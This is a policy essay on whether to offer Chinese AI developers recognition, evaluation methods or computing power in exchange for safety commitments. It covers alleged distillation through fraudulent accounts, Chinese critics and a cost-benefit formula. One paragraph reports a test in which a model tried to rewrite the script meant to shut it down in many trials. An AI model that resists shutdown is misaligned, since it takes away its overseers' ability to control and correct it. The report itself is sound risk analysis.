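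Safety research can also improve products. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes models both safer and more useful by training them to produce the kind of answers people rate highly. Evaluators have had a similar effect. They look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, and one of these, telling it to "think step by step", raised scores on many tasks. Some developers now build that instruction into their products. A test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants to develop that ability a way to measure progress.

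Armed forces might benefit as well, since they have good reason to want AI that follows orders and can be shut down. The China AI Safety and Development Association includes CCID, a research centre that also provides testing services to the military industry, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). There is no evidence that CCID has passed safety methods to weapons makers, but a foreign partner would struggle to rule it out.

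A company on the Entity List could also use its signature to argue against export controls, saying that it meets the same safety standard as Google and that Washington has no reason to treat it differently. This hasn't worked for Zhipu, but companies want delisting enough that they would probably try it.

A developer could also accept the inducement and ignore its safety commitment. McGuire says that China has a poor record of keeping arms-control commitments and that nobody could verify an agreement limiting its AI. The China Media Project, a research group, argues that foreigners should measure China's many promises and regulations against "observable safety failures".

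### The dispute over training on American models

American developers accuse Chinese labs of distillation, or training on American models' answers, and this makes them reluctant to share anything with those labs. OpenAI told the House China committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and had found new ways to hide what it was doing, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

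Eleven days later Anthropic published numbers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. Two of the three had signed safety pledges:

| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
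|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Signed | Signed |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Not signed | Not signed |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Not signed | Signed |

According to Anthropic, the labs went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which produces examples for teaching another model to reason. It also had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades to train its own model. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

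Anthropic competes with these companies, supports chip controls, and drew its conclusions mainly from records that outsiders can't inspect. But Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told Congress in April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations. That month the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused actors based mostly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill to name and sanction those responsible, which a House committee advanced. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List for distillation.

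Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and developers in many countries use it, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to train competitors. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, some of which describe the practice openly. In one project, researchers in Shanghai took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. When American officials complained at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing concrete.

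Neither safety pledge mentions training on a competitor's output, so MiniMax could have done everything Anthropic alleges without breaking either one. Western developers might want to add a clause against the practice. Anthropic objects to it on safety grounds, saying that a model trained this way is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. But the clause would also protect American companies' business, and Chinese developers would see that. A pledge could address the danger more directly by requiring tests of the finished model's safeguards, whatever data it was trained on.

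### The case for offering them

If a criminal uses a Chinese model to attack a hospital, or a model escapes its developer's control, the damage could spread beyond China. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment makes this argument in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) and wants the two governments to compare how they test for extreme risks. A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so foreigners benefit from better tests in China before a release, even if they never use the model.

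Singer's colleague Matt Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce risks for its own reasons and a limited exchange of methods would help both do it better. As a rule of thumb for what to share, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) suggests that if a technique makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it.

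*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also favours a modest exchange of technical practice. Tech Policy Press lists the columnist Thomas Friedman, the author Sebastian Mallaby and the former diplomat David Meale among those calling for cooperation. Scientists at a 2026 meeting in Singapore compared AI to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete but share safety information. Some advances in AI safety likewise give little competitive advantage, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

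Thorbecke describes a "but-China" argument, that the United States can't slow down because of its rival. American companies would find this argument harder to make if Chinese developers visibly tested their models and held some back. They might not act differently, though, since Trump opposes slowing down and American labs would still be competing commercially.

These writers are closer to McGuire than they may seem. Singer and Sheehan both reject trading chips for safety promises, and MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the talks. McGuire accepts that a terrorist with an AI-designed biological weapon would threaten both countries, and would allow a dialogue confined to safety. The supporters mostly want governments and experts to share knowledge, and none proposes rewarding a company just for signing a safety commitment.

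### What Chinese critics suspect

Many Chinese commentators think the Americans are the ones using safety as a cover. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) makes this argument in response to Dario Amodei's proposal to slow frontier development. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology research institute in Beijing, says the leading American companies want to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers by writing their advantage into the industry's rules. The article also objects that these companies haven't slowed down themselves.

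Chinese suspicion extends to the American government. Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China, according to a column in Jewish World Review. Xi Jinping said in July that people must always control AI, but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". The journal Wenhua Zongheng, which published a Chinese translation of the CNAS report, wrote that lists of threats like the report's mainly serve to lobby for suppressing China.

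Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, is a milder critic. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao writes that Washington has moved from governing innovation to trying to win a race, but still sees safety as one of the few areas where the two countries can work together.

The critics have reason to question American motives. American developers would profit from rules that slowed their competitors, and the White House has made safety harder to distinguish from rivalry by restricting Chinese companies regardless of their safety records. But a rule that benefits a company can still be necessary. The claim that American labs never slow themselves down is also no longer true, since OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some training in November.

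China's worry about permanent inferiority will be harder to remove. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing won't accept a deal on the pace of development that keeps it in second place for good. Salib proposes that Washington threaten to throttle Chinese AI, then drop the threat in exchange for limits on both sides. Such threats would give Chinese developers even more reason to distrust an invitation to a safety group.

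### Where the two sides disagree

The argument turns mostly on four questions of fact:

- How much does the benefit add to a developer's abilities?
- Would the developer get it anyway?
- Can outsiders check what the developer does in return?
- How large is the danger that both countries share?

Of the inducements, computing power clearly adds the most to China's AI capability. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026, and that tighter controls could stretch the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. Moonshot expects that losing overseas computing would double the time between its releases, which suggests a similarly important effect.

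The effect of distillation is less certain. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people who know the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Zhipu's recent experience supports both views. American defences against distillation helped delay its next flagship. But The Business Times reports that in November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let the model match others three or four times its size.

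Trust is worth much less than either, at least through sales. Zhipu's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and has doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI. If it doubles again to $210 million in 2026 and a good safety reputation adds 5%, the gain would be $10.5 million. That would rent about 170 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year at the late-November price of $7.19 per chip-hour, while training a frontier model takes thousands of chips.

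Investors could make trust more valuable by paying more for shares in a developer with a good safety record. CAISI put Zhipu's market value at $65 billion in July. If a good safety record raised Zhipu's share price by 1%, and it then sold new shares equal to 5% of the company, it would collect about $33 million more. That is still a small sum for a frontier developer, though both percentages are guesses.

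Sharing published methods gives a rival very little, because Chinese developers can already get much of what safety researchers know. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used British test software without signing a pledge in return, and Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries.

This reply has a drawback, because a benefit that developers can get without making a commitment gives them no reason to make one. The safest benefits to offer are often useless as inducements, and computing power, which companies want most, is the most dangerous to offer. Benefits such as recognition and lighter supervision are useful exceptions, because a host or regulator can withhold them and they teach a company little about building AI.

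McGuire is probably right that outsiders couldn't verify a secret promise to stop training. But they can verify much about open-weight models, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and anyone can see whether a developer published its test results before release. Outsiders can't see what a company keeps on its own machines or what it supplies to the military. Sheehan adds that experts can usually tell in conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, though that doesn't show what the other side will do.

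**Shared danger.** The evidence so far shows a real but limited danger. When UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target. The best American models did so in about 20 cases. Kimi K3 did complete one simulated attack on a company network, but so had four closed models that were already publicly available. Closed-model developers can monitor users and cut them off, which Moonshot can't do once people have Kimi K3's weights.

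The evidence on loss of control comes from artificial tests. According to ChinaTechNews, Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40% of tests without extra guardrails and 12% with them. A model that does this in a test can't yet escape its developer, but later models will be more capable.

### A rough way to weigh them

Sheehan's rule of thumb can be turned into a comparison. Let D be the harm that the giver expects from accidents and misuse involving Chinese models, and s the fraction of it that the inducement would prevent. Let R be the harm it expects from China's deliberate use of AI against it, and g the fraction by which the inducement would increase that. The inducement is worth offering if

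s × D > g × R.

If s is 25% and g is 2%, the exchange is worthwhile unless R is more than 12.5 times D. If there is only an even chance that the developer will use the technique, s falls to 12.5% and the limit falls to 6.25 times D. By contrast, if providing computing power raised g to 20% and reduced accidents by only 5%, the exchange would be worthwhile only if D were more than four times R.

Nobody can measure these quantities. A more capable model could also cause worse accidents, which would reduce s. But the formula shows why the two sides disagree. McGuire expects s to be close to zero because he doubts that China would keep its word, while Sheehan thinks careful selection can keep g small.

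### From recognition to computing power

It makes sense to order the inducements by what they transfer:

| Inducement | What the developer receives | Likely gain in capability | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit recognition | Standing and publicity | Almost none | Yes, at the next summit |
| Legal certainty in Europe | Lower compliance costs and easier sales | Small, through revenue | Largely |
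| Common safety procedures and incident formats | Knowledge that both sides mostly have | Very small | No, but there is little to lose |
| Evaluation methods | Knowledge of how to test a model, and sometimes how to improve it | Small to moderate | No |
| Private test questions and details of attacks | Sensitive technical information | Moderate, with a risk of misuse | No |
| Computing power | The means to train stronger models | Large | Future access only |

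Bucknall and colleagues rank areas of research in a similar order. They judge that rivals can more easily work together on shared procedures and methods for verifying claims about AI systems than on evaluations or shared infrastructure. Verifying how much computing power a training run used, for example, probably wouldn't help anyone build a better model. But inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and security, so even verification needs limits.

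Evaluation methods differ in how much sensitive information they reveal. A test for false or biased answers reveals little, while a realistic test of attacks on a power grid might reveal how the grid works. Singer would let the two countries discuss how to organise red teams, but not the prompts those teams use to extract sensitive data or the specialist biology knowledge they feed into models.

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. The locks reduced a danger to both countries, and the early ones were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. This precedent supports sharing simple safeguards with an enemy, but it is weak evidence for sharing AI training methods, because AI safety methods are seldom so easy to separate from the product.

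### Limiting the risk

The simplest safeguard is the condition already suggested for summits and test-writing groups, that developers qualify to take part by publishing a framework and test results instead of by signing. An independent evaluator should check the results first. A company that signed and did nothing more would then have no credential to show export officials.

The giver should also spread the benefit over time. A developer that receives everything at the start has nothing to lose from being caught (L in the earlier formula for compliance is zero), so it should have to qualify again for each new flagship model. This works for recognition and committee seats, but knowledge can't be taken back, so the giver should share methods only if it could accept the developer keeping them after a breach.

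Export decisions should stay separate from safety recognition. A host could state in writing that its recognition concerns published safety work and has no bearing on chip licences or the Entity List. Companies might still cite the recognition when seeking licences or delisting, but officials could easily point to the statement. The statement would also make the offer less attractive to Zhipu, which probably wants delisting more than recognition.

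Another risk is that a partner could hide a flaw in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in public and paying people who find weaknesses.

A host also has to decide what counts as a breach, and an accusation from a competitor shouldn't be enough. Anthropic's complaint about MiniMax may well be accurate, but nobody outside the companies can easily test it, and Chinese developers would expect American ones to use such complaints against them. It is much safer to withdraw a benefit over a breach that an independent evaluator can reproduce. If a developer says its model refuses to help with cyberattacks but the version with published weights does help, evaluators in London, Singapore and Shanghai can all run the same test.
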